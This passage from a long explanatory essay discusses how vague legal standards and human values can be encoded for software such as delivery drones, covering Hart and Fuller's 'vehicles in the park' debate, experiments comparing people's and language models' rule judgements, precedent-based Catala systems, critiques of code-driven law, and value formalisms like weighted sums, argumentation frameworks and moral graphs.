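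Updating by loading the latest official text is also unsafe. Korea's consolidated legislation keeps every past addendum at the foot of the text, including expired ones, so software has to work out which ones still apply. The US tax authority publishes many of the amounts for each year in the autumn before, so a program that uses the newest document in December will apply next year's amounts to this year's income. Using the wrong year's law changed the tax by at least 1% in half of the American returns in Bae's sample.

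In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair suggest also using the solver search to compare a statute before and after an amendment, to find consequences the drafters did not intend. Suppose a country changes its law so that drivers no longer have to cross a solid line for an ambulance. The road authority could have a solver list every situation in which the old and new encodings differ. Each should include a siren and a solid line. If the list also includes a situation with no emergency vehicle nearby, the new encoding has changed a rule that the legislature left alone.

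## Legal terms that need judgement

A solver can compare two encodings only if each of their conditions is either true or false. "There is a siren behind the car" meets this requirement, but someone must decide what counts as safe before "the operator flew safely" does. In a passage that HackerNoon quotes, the 2023 report by VERSES and Dentons says that drones in the Flying Forward trial automatically followed encoded rules, even ambiguous ones such as "UA operators must fly safely" (UA is short for unmanned aircraft). The passage does not define "safely" and relies on HSML to flag such rules for lawmakers.

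Lawmakers may take years to clarify a flagged rule, but the drone has to fly this afternoon. Suppose the wind picks up while it is carrying laboratory samples past a school. Its height is legal and no zone forbids its route. It can continue, turn back or land, and the flag does not help it choose. Software that ignores flagged rules would let the drone fly in any wind, while software that treats them as violated until someone clarifies them would prevent any drone from taking off.

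Peter Stockburger, a lawyer at Dentons, raised the same difficulty in a discussion summarised in VERSES's *The Future of Global AI Governance Webinar Series, Part 2*. He cited "be reasonably safe" and a ban on unfair business practices as examples, and said that courts often work out such concepts from the circumstances. According to the same summary, translation into HSML begins with software that picks out the times, activities, users, domains and spaces in a legal text. In "UA operators must fly safely", it would find a user and an activity, but "safely", the word that sets the standard operators must meet, fits none of those categories.

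"Safely" is better described as vague than ambiguous, because it has one meaning without a sharp boundary. An ambiguous word such as "bank" has several meanings, and a drafter can remove the ambiguity by choosing one. Legislators often choose vague words deliberately because they cannot list, for example, every dangerous way to fly, so they would learn nothing new from a report that the word is vague.

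### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish between *rules*, which fix in advance how to judge an action, and *standards*, which leave some of that to be decided when a case arises. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) illustrates the difference with "the speed limit is 55 mph" and "drive at a reasonable speed". The paper cites the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's observation that rules take more effort to write, while standards shift the effort to whoever interprets them. A standard for drones would need a fresh interpretation on every flight, so writing a rule once looks attractive, but a rule can cover too much or too little, and new technology can make it obsolete.

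Even a rule with no obviously vague words sometimes needs interpretation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a *penumbra* of debatable cases that share some features of the standard case and lack others. He later called this feature of language *open texture*, a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

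Hart argued that deduction cannot settle cases in the penumbra. A program can deduce that the rule forbids a thing once it is told that the thing is a vehicle, but "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether it is one. That decision can still be rational. A judge can have good reasons for holding that an aeroplane is not a vehicle under this rule, including reasons about what the law ought to achieve, even though those reasons don't prove it.

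Open texture limits how well software can flag terms that need judgement. A search for vague words would find "safely" and "reasonable" but probably miss "vehicle", which seems precise but leaves unclear whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers electric scooters. Hart expected this problem because inventions keep creating cases that lawmakers did not foresee.

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied to Hart that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. He gave the example of a group of patriots who wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously did not forbid the memorial. If he was right, a machine that uses a perfect definition of "vehicle" will still misapply the rule unless it also accounts for the rule's purpose.

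### How people apply the vehicles rule

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested whether people follow a rule's wording or its purpose. They gave 200 volunteers short stories about four rules: no vehicles in the park, no shoes in the house, no sleeping at the station and no mobile phones in class. In each story, someone violated the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. The table uses the shoe rule, meant to keep the floor clean, as its example, but the percentages cover all four rules.

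| What the person violated | Example | Judged to have broken the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | Walks in wearing dirty boots | 93% |
| Text only | Tries on brand-new shoes indoors | 62% |
| Purpose only | Walks in barefoot with muddy feet | 22% |
| Neither | Walks in barefoot with clean feet | 4% |

Wording mattered more than purpose, which favours Hart, but purpose clearly mattered too. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern. The vehicles rule was the one exception. The researchers had chosen a toy car as a case that would violate the rule's wording but not its purpose. Most participants seem to have thought that a toy car was not a vehicle, so even the researchers designing the experiment misjudged where others would draw the rule's boundary.

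In another experiment, Struchiner and colleagues used 24 borderline cases. In one, a law forbids sending text messages while driving, and a driver who dictates a message to his phone causes a serious accident. Separate groups judged whether he had broken the law, whether he had violated its text and whether he was morally to blame. Across the cases, judgements about whether the rule was broken followed judgements of blame about as closely as they followed judgements about the text. So for a word like "safely", where nearly every disputed case is borderline, an encoder cannot expect people's judgements to depend mainly on the wording.

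Judges who want to know what ordinary people mean by a word often consult dictionaries or databases of published text. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) tested both tools on Hart's example. He asked 206 people whether each of ten things, such as a car, was a vehicle. One group relied on their own understanding of the word. Another saw only a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", and a third saw only data on the words that often appear nearby, such as "electric" and "motor". Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the invented word "ailac" for the last two groups so that they could not use what they already knew.

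Across his experiments, people who used the dictionary sometimes applied the term very broadly, counting even roller skates as vehicles, while those with the usage data recognised typical examples, such as cars, more reliably than less typical ones, such as aeroplanes. Their verdicts differed from ordinary judgement 20–35% of the time on average, and 80–100% of the time on the hardest items. Law students and judges performed much like the other participants.

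An ontology resembles the dictionary in this experiment. If HSML defined a vehicle as a thing that carries people or goods, a machine with no other knowledge of the word could turn roller skaters away from the park. Machines from every manufacturer would do the same, because they would share the definition.

### Whether language models agree with people

Language models learn words from how people use them, so they might avoid this mistake. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave stories like Struchiner's to 115 people and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They ran each model 240 times. One of the four rules was again the ban on vehicles in the park. Some participants and model runs got stories that were already online. Others got matching stories written after the models' training data ended, so the models could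 not have memorised them.

Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. People unexpectedly gave slightly less weight to the text in the new stories, and so did all four models. In a follow-up with smaller, newer models such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the researchers varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. They then correlated the models' average ratings for each of 32 situations with people's. The median correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the lowest was 0.775.

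These correlations are high partly because half of the 32 situations are easy cases, in which text and purpose support the same answer. The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first study, people's ratings of a situation had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points on a seven-point scale, while the models' averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.70. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can make a question look settled when the public is split over it.

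Real contracts seem to be harder. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people on 138 yes-or-no items based on insurance contracts, and concludes in its title that large-scale pretraining does not sufficiently prepare models for such work. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the phrasing of a question affects leading models less than smaller ones, and that leading models agree with people to some extent. It also reports that they still give some implausible answers when they have to choose yes or no, as a drone would have to in a rising wind.

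Some judges already consult these models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping", and how Judge Joshua Deahl asked it whether spending more than an hour in a car in 98-degree heat harms a dog. Supporters expect models to be cheap, more accurate than dictionaries, and more consistent than individual judges. Critics doubt their reliability. Unlike these judges, who could disregard the model's answer, a drone would act on it.

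Different models can also interpret the same standard differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked five models whether responses complied with vague rules, and in some scenarios at least one model disagreed with the rest. Most models tended to read rules broadly, but most read the instruction to "be ethical and moral" narrowly. If two drone makers relied on different models, their drones could therefore follow different safety standards under the same law.

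### Thresholds, lists and human decisions

The simplest way to encode "safely" is to replace it with numbers. A regulator could require drones to stay 30 metres from people and to land when gusts exceed 12 metres per second. Any drone could check these conditions, and a solver could compare two companies' versions of them. But the distance limit would forbid lowering a defibrillator to someone who has collapsed in a field, while allowing a drone to pass 31 metres from a nervous horse and its rider. Choosing the numbers also means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and an engineer will make that decision if the regulator doesn't.

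Traffic law reduces the problem by using numbers and standards together. A British driver who stays below the speed limit in thick fog can still be guilty of careless driving. A drone's software could likewise be required to stay within its thresholds, without counting this as proof that a flight is safe.

An encoder can also list typical cases. For the park, the forbidden list would include cars, lorries and motorcycles, and the permitted list would include prams and wheelchairs. The lists capture the core of the rule well, but the encoder must choose a default for everything else. Software that admits anything not on the forbidden list will let in electric scooters when they first appear, while software that admits only what is on the permitted list will keep out a new design of wheelchair.

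Asking a person meets Hart's demand that someone take responsibility. The 1986 program for the British Nationality Act did this by prompting its user to decide whether an applicant was of good character. A drone can often hover or land while it waits for an answer, though this uses some battery, but there is no time to wait when a car has an ambulance behind it. People also disagree, as the law students labelling EU legislation did. When Struchiner and colleagues asked whether a guide dog broke a restaurant's "no dogs" rule, 48% said yes. An operator who has to answer hundreds of such requests a day may start approving them without much thought.

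### Precedents and language models

Courts reduce such disagreement by comparing a new case with decided ones. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, October 2026) combines this method with formal rules and a language model. It applies the combination to Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, which lets an insolvency practitioner cancel deals that a debtor made before going bankrupt. In the paper's example, a director sells the company car to himself some months before the bankruptcy and sets the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company.

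The insolvency practitioner can cancel a deal if it was a legal act, was voluntary, and harmed the creditors as a group. The debtor must also have known, or had reason to know, that it would harm them. If the other party gave something in return, that party must have known or had reason to know this too. Boven and colleagues wrote these conditions by hand in Catala, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Voluntariness, harm and knowledge depend heavily on case law, so the Catala program leaves them as yes-or-no inputs.

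For each of these three terms, the software searches 846 Dutch judgments for similar cases in which a court ruled on the same point. A language model reads those cases and gives a yes-or-no answer with reasons. Catala then combines the answers and does the date arithmetic.

The researchers tested three models on ten cases. The models reached the right verdict in six or seven, depending on the model and the number of precedents retrieved. Tossing a coin would give at least seven right verdicts about one time in six, so a sample this small cannot show that the system works. Most of the cases came from a journal that publishes noteworthy judgments, and routine cases would probably be easier. Retrieving precedents made no clear difference to the scores, though it added something to the models' reasons that a lawyer could check.

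The models did reasonably well on whether a deal was voluntary (F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.89) and on harm to creditors (0.75 to 0.86), but scored only 0.10 to 0.25 on the inputs about knowledge. Without precedents, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the knowledge inputs that should have been "yes", but only 16% of its "yes" answers were right. These inputs are difficult partly because courts consider things that a summary of the facts may omit. In one case, the court treated the debtor's knowledge as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it, which the models could hardly have inferred.

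Precedents did not make the models agree either. In a case about money that a debtor had passed on to a third party, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 cited the same earlier judgment for opposite conclusions. Gemini classified the payment as one that left less for the creditors, as in the precedent. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two cases, as the court did, because the payment corrected a bank's mistake. Both answers were defensible, since lawyers on opposite sides use precedents in much the same way, but the Catala program required a single answer.

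The formal part prevented one kind of mistake. A model from the French company Mistral placed a 2005 deal within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, which would have created a presumption that the parties knew about the harm. The Catala program compared the dates and did not apply the presumption. Keeping the model's answers separate from the formal rules also lets a lawyer see which input was wrong, but it doesn't improve the answers themselves.

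A model can err by applying a law too rigidly or by relying on unsupported grounds, and it is useful to know which it tends to do. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes three judgments written by lawyers for each of 256 criminal cases from 18 countries: the one the court reached, one that applied the statute mechanically, and one that relied on unsupported grounds. The researchers used 128 of the cases to test which judgment each model's decision was closest to. GPT-5.6 was closest to the court's in 94% of them, and seven of its eight misses were closer to the mechanical judgment. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, was closest to the court's in only 34%, and to the unsupported one in 45%. A drone that carries a small model in case it loses its connection might therefore invent reasons for a decision more often than it applies the law too rigidly.

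For the flight past the school, a sensible design would use several of these methods. Fixed limits on wind and distance would rule out the clearly dangerous flights. A language model could assess what the limits leave out, such as children running towards the landing site, and could make the drone more cautious but never relax a limit. If the model's assessment was uncertain, the drone would hold its position and request instructions from its operator. Its makers would still have to decide what it does if the operator doesn't answer, because landing beside a playground may be worse than flying on.

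### The objection to code-driven law

Some legal theorists object to settling such questions in software at all. The best known are Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher in Brussels, and Laurence Diver, who has worked with her on computational law. They start from Hart's point that a natural-language text does not settle how it applies. Someone has to interpret it, and the people it affects can argue for a different interpretation before an independent court. On this view, the gap between a law's text and its enforcement protects people because it gives them time and grounds to object.

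A programmer who encodes a legal term chooses one interpretation before any case arises. If the code also controls a gate or a vehicle, the machine enforces that interpretation at once. In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), Hildebrandt warns that this freezes the future, since today's interpretation will govern situations that nobody foresaw. Diver calls the result "computational legalism", in which people can only comply with a rule and have no chance to question it.

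A driver who crosses a solid line to let an ambulance pass, where the law makes no express exception, may have to explain herself in court. If the judge excuses her, later drivers benefit from the decision. A car whose software cannot cross the line never creates such a case, so the court never has a chance to develop the law.

VERSES's supporters have described the absence of people as an advantage, as in the passage quoted by HackerNoon, which promotes compliance "without manual intervention or human involvement". Casanovas, de Koker and Hashmi (2022), in *Law, Socio-Legal Governance, the Internet of Things, and Industry 4.0*, quote a similar claim about government technology, that machine-readable legislation leaves no room for interpretation and makes the law as implemented identical to the law as passed. They work on machine-readable law themselves, but they reject this idea as part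 of the problem and say the field has never aimed to replace institutions run by people.

The objection is much stronger against automatic enforcement than against encoding alone, since people can still challenge a benefits calculator's result. Officials also settle on interpretations, often without writing them down. If the hospital's employee always turns away drones with cameras, a courier may never learn that this is the employee's own reading of the privacy rules. With a published encoding, the courier could at least see which interpretation to challenge.

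### Replies to the objection

A government could publish its encoding as a non-binding interpretation alongside others. LegalRuleML can already record competing interpretations of a rule. But a machine has to act on one of them, and if every manufacturer loads the government's version to avoid liability, that version will bind people in practice.

A legislature can also provide that the enacted text prevails whenever it conflicts with the code. Courts can then still reject the programmer's reading, and doing so gives the authority a reason to correct the encoding. This protects people who can afford to go to court and whose loss a court can still repair, but it does little for a patient whose laboratory samples spoiled while a hospital's server was refusing the drone.

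A right of appeal is useful only if the appeal is heard quickly enough for the decision in question. A review within weeks may be enough for a refused benefit, but a courier company whose drone is refused a flight needs a duty officer who can overrule the server within minutes, and a record of the refusal for a later complaint. EU data protection law gives individuals a right to human review of some fully automated decisions about them, but the courier company would not normally qualify.

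The last response is to draft the text and the code together, as New Zealand's *Better Rules* project did. A programmer who had to encode "fly safely" would ask the drafters what a drone should do in a gust. The drafters could then set limits for wind and distance, keep "safely" to cover hazards they had not thought of, and name the person who decides what to do when a drone reports one. But people who have to produce working code may choose a number even where a standard would protect the public better.

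## Representing human values

Someone encoding a legal requirement to "fly safely" can start from the statute and the court decisions that apply it, but values such as privacy, fairness and kindness have no official text. Although privacy laws exist, people also care about privacy where no law protects it, for example when a drone flies lawfully over someone sunbathing in a garden.

Researchers also disagree on which values to encode. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, identified 3,307 values expressed by Claude and 2,483 stated by users. Psychologists use much shorter lists. Shalom Schwartz's theory, the most common starting point in this field, has ten broad values. *Position* (2024), a review of alignment research, began with Schwartz's list and added two types of value for AI tools, usability and human-likeness. It also found that the values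 examined in alignment studies are often ambiguous and inconsistent.

Values can also be upheld or violated to different degrees. A car either crosses a solid line or stays behind it, but a flight can intrude on privacy a little or a lot. One person's values can also conflict. A patient waiting for test results may want the courier's drone to fly fast and still dislike having drones over her garden. According to Schwartz, this is normal, because acting on any value has consequences that conflict with some other values. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) formalises this idea and finds that some pairs of values are always in conflict. Priorities can also differ between people. The patient's neighbour, who is not waiting for results, may care only about not having drones overhead.

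### Two routes for a drone

Suppose the courier's drone can reach the laboratory by two routes. Route A follows the railway, and route B is shorter but passes over back gardens. Someone has scored both from 0 to 1 on privacy and speed:

| | Privacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Route B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The usual way to combine such scores is a weighted sum. If privacy has weight *w* and speed has the remaining 1 − *w*, then:

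> score of A = 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.5*w*
>
> score of B = 0.4*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

The scores are equal when 0.9*w* = 0.4, which gives *w* = 4/9, or about 0.44. The drone follows the railway if *w* is higher and flies over the gardens if it is lower. If a city gives both values equal weight, route A scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.60.

This result depends heavily on the scores. If an engineer remembers that flats overlook the railway and lowers route A's privacy score to 0.7, the choice flips at 4/7 instead, and the same city gets route B. The result also depends on the scale. Programmers often stretch scores so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Route A would then score 1 on privacy and 0 on speed, route B would score the reverse, and the choice would flip at 1/2. A city with a privacy weight of 0.47 would therefore get route A on the original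 scale and route B on the stretched one, even though its view of privacy was the same.

Whoever sets the scores and the weight makes a moral judgement about how much privacy a faster delivery is worth. Publishing the numbers has some benefit, because a resident can dispute a published 0.4 more easily than a programmer's unstated judgement. But a weighted sum assumes that enough speed can make up for any loss of privacy. A city that rejects this assumption could set a minimum privacy score, such as 0.5, which would rule out route B whatever the weight.

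### Scoring norms by the changes they bring

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) represents a value as a preference between states of the world. For each pair of states, a number from −1 to 1 measures how much a particular person prefers the second to the first with respect to that value. For example, someone who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a change from unequal to equal pay.

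A norm changes what actions lead to. Without income tax, receiving a salary adds the whole salary to a person's money, and with a 20% tax it adds four-fifths. To judge a norm, the program follows many possible sequences of actions under it and averages the preference for each step:

> alignment of a norm with a value = sum of the preferences for all steps / number of steps

The inputs are a model of the world, a set of norms and a person's preferences, and the output is a number for each norm.

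Sierra and colleagues tested this on a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The norms were three tax systems: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that took 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. They wrote four definitions of a preference for "equality" and sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds.

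In one set of games, the first player always cooperated and the second chose at random. Under the strictest definition, which compares the gap between the players' totals with the larger total, the graduated tax was best for the first player. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves that proportion unchanged. Under two more moderate definitions, which combined equality with personal gain, the three systems did equally well. Under the fourth, no tax was best and the graduated tax was worst.

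The fourth definition ranks higher personal gain above lower, regardless of equality, so it is not about equality in the ordinary sense. The model still allows that label because it includes no check that a preference matches the value it is named after. The calculation also treats every possible step as equally likely, so an emergency the drone faces once a year could count as much as an everyday delivery. Sierra and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic.

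*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that work in this field often relies on functions that specify how far a norm promotes a value, but rarely formalises those functions. It cites the model by Sierra and colleagues as an exception.

### Trees of values

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) breaks values down into more specific concepts. An abstract value such as fairness is at the top of a tree, narrower interpretations branch off below it, and each branch should end in a property that software can measure. Every item has an importance, and a general concept's importance is the average of the importances of the items directly beneath it. Given a record or model of how a group behaves, a program calculates how far the behaviour satisfies each property, multiplies this by the property's importance and averages the results.

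The example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, so that nobody would keep asking for help without offering any. A community supporting older people rejected this because its older members mostly need help and cannot return it. There, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The tree stores both interpretations, and each community sets the importance of any it rejects to zero. After seeing the second interpretation, the single mothers adopted it alongside their own.

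That is a real advantage over a single definition, since the communities can see where they differ. But in this framework the users agree on the abstract concepts, and engineers write the measurable properties. Osman and d'Inverno's own text shows what can go wrong at that step. Their property for balanced give and take is:

> number of requests / number of offers > 1

A person satisfies this condition only if she asks for help more often than she offers it, which is the reverse of the stated aim. The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same fault, so it rates her as fairer the more she takes. The revised version of February 2026 still contains this mistake, a silent error like those in encoded laws.

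### Letting the audience rank the arguments

Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* uses an audience's ranking of values instead of scores. The input is a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, the value each argument promotes, and the audience's ranking. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The output is the set of arguments that the audience can consistently accept.

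He applies this to a dispute from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The dispute is over whether Hal was justified and whether he must compensate Carla.

| Argument | Value | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: Hal may use another person's property to save his life | Life | *b*, *e* |
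| *b*: Hal is justified only if he compensates Carla | Property | *c* |
| *c*: Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | *d*, *f* |
| *d*: Poverty is no defence against theft | Property | *a* |
| *e*: Hal endangers Carla's life by using her insulin | Life | *b* |
| *f*: Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's | Life | *a* |

If the audience ranks life above property, *b* cannot defeat *e*, so *e* is accepted and defeats *a*. No remaining argument then attacks *d* or *f*, so both are accepted. Argument *f* defeats *c*, the only argument attacking *b*, so *b* is accepted too. If the audience ranks property above life, *c* cannot defeat *b*, so *b* is accepted and defeats both *a* and *e*. Again, *d* and *f* are accepted and *c* is rejected.

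Both audiences therefore accept *b*, *d* and *f*, and agree that Hal must replace the insulin. Bench-Capon calls such arguments *objectively acceptable*. People who disagree about values can still agree on a decision, and software can find these cases by checking every ranking. But the agreement depends on the facts. If Carla were a pharmacist without diabetes, argument *e* would not arise. An audience that put life first would then let Hal take the insulin without paying, and one that put property first would not.

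For the drone, the argument "take route A because it protects privacy" and the argument "take route B because it is faster" attack each other, and the ranking of values determines which one prevails. No one has to choose numerical weights such as 0.9 or 0.4. But an audience that ranks privacy first would get route A even if it avoided flying over only one garden and took an hour longer, because a ranking doesn't record how much each route promotes a value.

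### A standard vocabulary for ethical robots

The IEEE has a separate standard for ethics in robots, IEEE 7007-2021. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first industry standard to provide ontologies for robot ethics. It contains a general ontology and four others, which cover norms and ethical principles, data protection, transparency, and violations. Developers use the standard to describe a robot's situation, plans and norms. Software can then determine, for example, which norms a plan must satisfy or who is responsible for a violation.

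In one example, a robot advises rescue teams during a flood. One norm obliges it to send emergency services to areas at high risk of flooding, and another forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. The second norm becomes a rule that disables any evacuation whose destination is labelled "unsafe", though someone still has to decide which areas get that label.

The ontology has a category called "ethical dilemma" for cases where norms conflict or no choice is clearly acceptable. A care robot could use it to record the conflict between respecting an elderly man's autonomy and protecting his health when he refuses his medicine. But the standard does not prescribe any norms or ethical theory, so the record would not determine what the robot should do. Under the standard, a robot acting alone cannot bear responsibility for violating a norm, so some person or company must.

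IEEE (2021) suggests using the standard as a guideline during development or as a reference taxonomy for people from different fields. This aim is realistic, since two manufacturers could use the standard to compare how their robots handle refusals of medicine, much as insurers use a shared accident form to compare claims. Houghtaling and colleagues expect the ontologies to be better validated as developers build applications with them.

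### What people attend to, and why

A resident's preference for route A does not show whether they want privacy, dislike noise or own shares in the railway. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that representations of values should include such reasons, and calls these representations *thick models of value*. The title refers to aligning both AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, with what people value.

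Edelman and colleagues' main criticism of preferences is that they mix values with everything else that affects a choice, including addiction and social pressure. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours may want connection with friends, but a system that learns from behaviour will record only a preference for scrolling. They also criticise written principles for language models as too loosely structured to support reliable reasoning. A thick model would restrict what counts as a value, for instance by excluding mere means to an end or requiring a link to a community's practices. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations.

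The most developed approach comes from three of the same researchers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the quiet counts as a value, because it reflects something she cares about for its own sake. A chatbot interviews each participant and summarises the answers on a *values card*, which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. "Honesty" could produce several cards, because one person might attend to the strength of the evidence for what she is saying and another to how the listener might misunderstand her.

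The researchers then combine the cards into a *moral graph*. Each link records that participants consider one value wiser than another in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. "Wiser" means that a person who adopts the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new one clarifies what mattered about it or balances it with other concerns. An algorithm originally designed to rank web pages finds the highest-ranked values, counting indirect links as well as direct ones. This process turns conversations and judgements into a map of which values should guide an AI in each context.

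### Eliciting values from people

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons used in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a values card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

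Afterwards, 89% of participants said the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. This is an impressive level of agreement on such divisive questions, but the procedure probably raised it. To create the links between values, participants read GPT-4's stories about people who moved from one value to another and judged whether each person had become wiser. The stories were designed to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method susceptible to the model's bias. Showing some participants stories with the same change reversed would help measure that effect.

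The graph also leaves out the roughly 4% of conflicts that participants could not resolve. An AI may need guidance most on these conflicts.

Participants were about as likely to endorse cards written for a different question (38.3%) as those written for their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean that some cards are so broad that they would suit almost any conversation.

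Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, allow for more than one shared set of values. They represent each person's values with scores and weights, as in the two-route example, and give each person a limit on how far a shared set may differ from their own. In a simulation, people connect with others whose values are within both sides' limits, then gradually move closer together while their original views pull them back. Each group that remains connected ends up with its own scores and weights.

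They applied this to 876 people who had rated six policies and given their reasons in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Other researchers had used these responses to estimate how each person ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination. With a middling limit, the simulation produced eight groups. Becoming the Netherlands' supplier of sustainable energy was the top policy for one group and the bottom policy for another. The tightest limit produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and the loosest produced a single group.

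Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their method produced agreed values closer to each person's own than earlier methods that seek one consensus. Some improvement was almost inevitable from splitting people into groups, since with 876 groups, one per person, the match would be exact. The more useful finding is that a single set of values for the whole municipality would have hidden eight quite different points of view.

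Their second test used survey data from 36 European countries and shows how much the results depend on how answers are coded. It classified people as "religious" if religion was important in their lives and as "permissive" if it was not, although plenty of people are neither. With the middling limit, the countries split into two groups, one more religious and mostly Eastern European, the other more permissive and mostly Western. The religious group came out as more favourable to both divorce and same-sex parents, which is the opposite of what one would expect, and the paper does not explain it. An accidental swap of the two groups' labels would produce the same result.

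### Values without a common scale

Many philosophers object that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Suppose a resident cannot say whether route A or route B is better. If she thought they were exactly equal, she would prefer route B once it became one minute faster. But she may still be unable to say which is better, which means she did not consider them equal. No pair of weighted sums can represent her view, since one sum is always greater than, less than or equal to the other. Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that their approach eventually requires commensurable values.

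One reply is to use a *partial order*, which ranks some options and leaves others unranked. A route counts as better only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A third route that scored 0.3 on both privacy and speed would rank below both A and B, so the drone could discard it without any weights, but A and B would remain unranked. Osman and d'Inverno also let people express importance as a partial order, but suggest that software could convert it into numbers, which would add comparisons that people had declined to make.

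Value-based argumentation can also use partial orders. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) defines an audience as a partial ordering of values. If the audience does not rank privacy against speed, the arguments for the two routes defeat each other and neither prevails.

A city could also adopt a range of weights instead of a single one. If residents accept any weight on privacy from 0.5 to 0.8, route A scores highest at every weight in the range. If they accept 0.3 to 0.6, the best route depends on the weight, so the software should report that the residents' values don't determine the choice. The drone still needs a route, so its operator must have a default or a person to ask. The log would then show that someone chose the route, whereas a single weight of 0.45 would make it look as if the residents' values had determined it.

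### Changing values and unfamiliar contexts

An encoding of values also goes out of date, but unlike a change in law, a change in values isn't marked by an amendment. If residents complain about drones over their gardens for a year and then stop, they may have learned that the drones carry no cameras, or they may have given up on being heard. A system that infers weights from complaints would lower the weight on privacy in both cases.

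Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. One sign of an improvement is that the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. A change would meet this test if it came from learning that the drones have no cameras, but not if residents had just given up. If the encoding included residents' reasons, someone could at least ask which had happened. But an AI that helps people reflect on their values can also influence them, and Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

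A weight chosen for one situation can also be wrong in another. Trees of values address this by letting each community reset the importance of every property, and moral graphs address it by attaching a context to every link. Both work only for contexts that someone has thought of. If a city chooses its weights for weekday deliveries, the drone will apply the same weights when it flies over a funeral, unless someone has listed funerals as a context and the software can recognise one.

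### Whose values a domain authority writes down

In the Spatial Web standard, a domain authority's credentials do not show whose values its norms express. Osman and d'Inverno let each field of application decide whose values to use. In their examples, the company that makes an assistive robot might define the robot's values in advance, a hospital might leave the decision to an elected board of doctors, and the users of an app might vote. These choices could lead to very different robots, because doctors may put a patient's health first where the patient would put independence first.

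Even an authority that consults everyone has to combine the answers. Suppose three neighbours put weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 on privacy. The average is 0.5, which selects route A. The weight that minimises the total distance from all three is 0.3, which selects route B, as would a majority vote. The weight that minimises the largest distance is 0.6, which selects route A again. In the earlier consensus methods that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used for comparison, minimising the total distance is called "utilitarian" and minimising the largest distance "egalitarian". Choosing between them is a moral decision on which the neighbours may also disagree.

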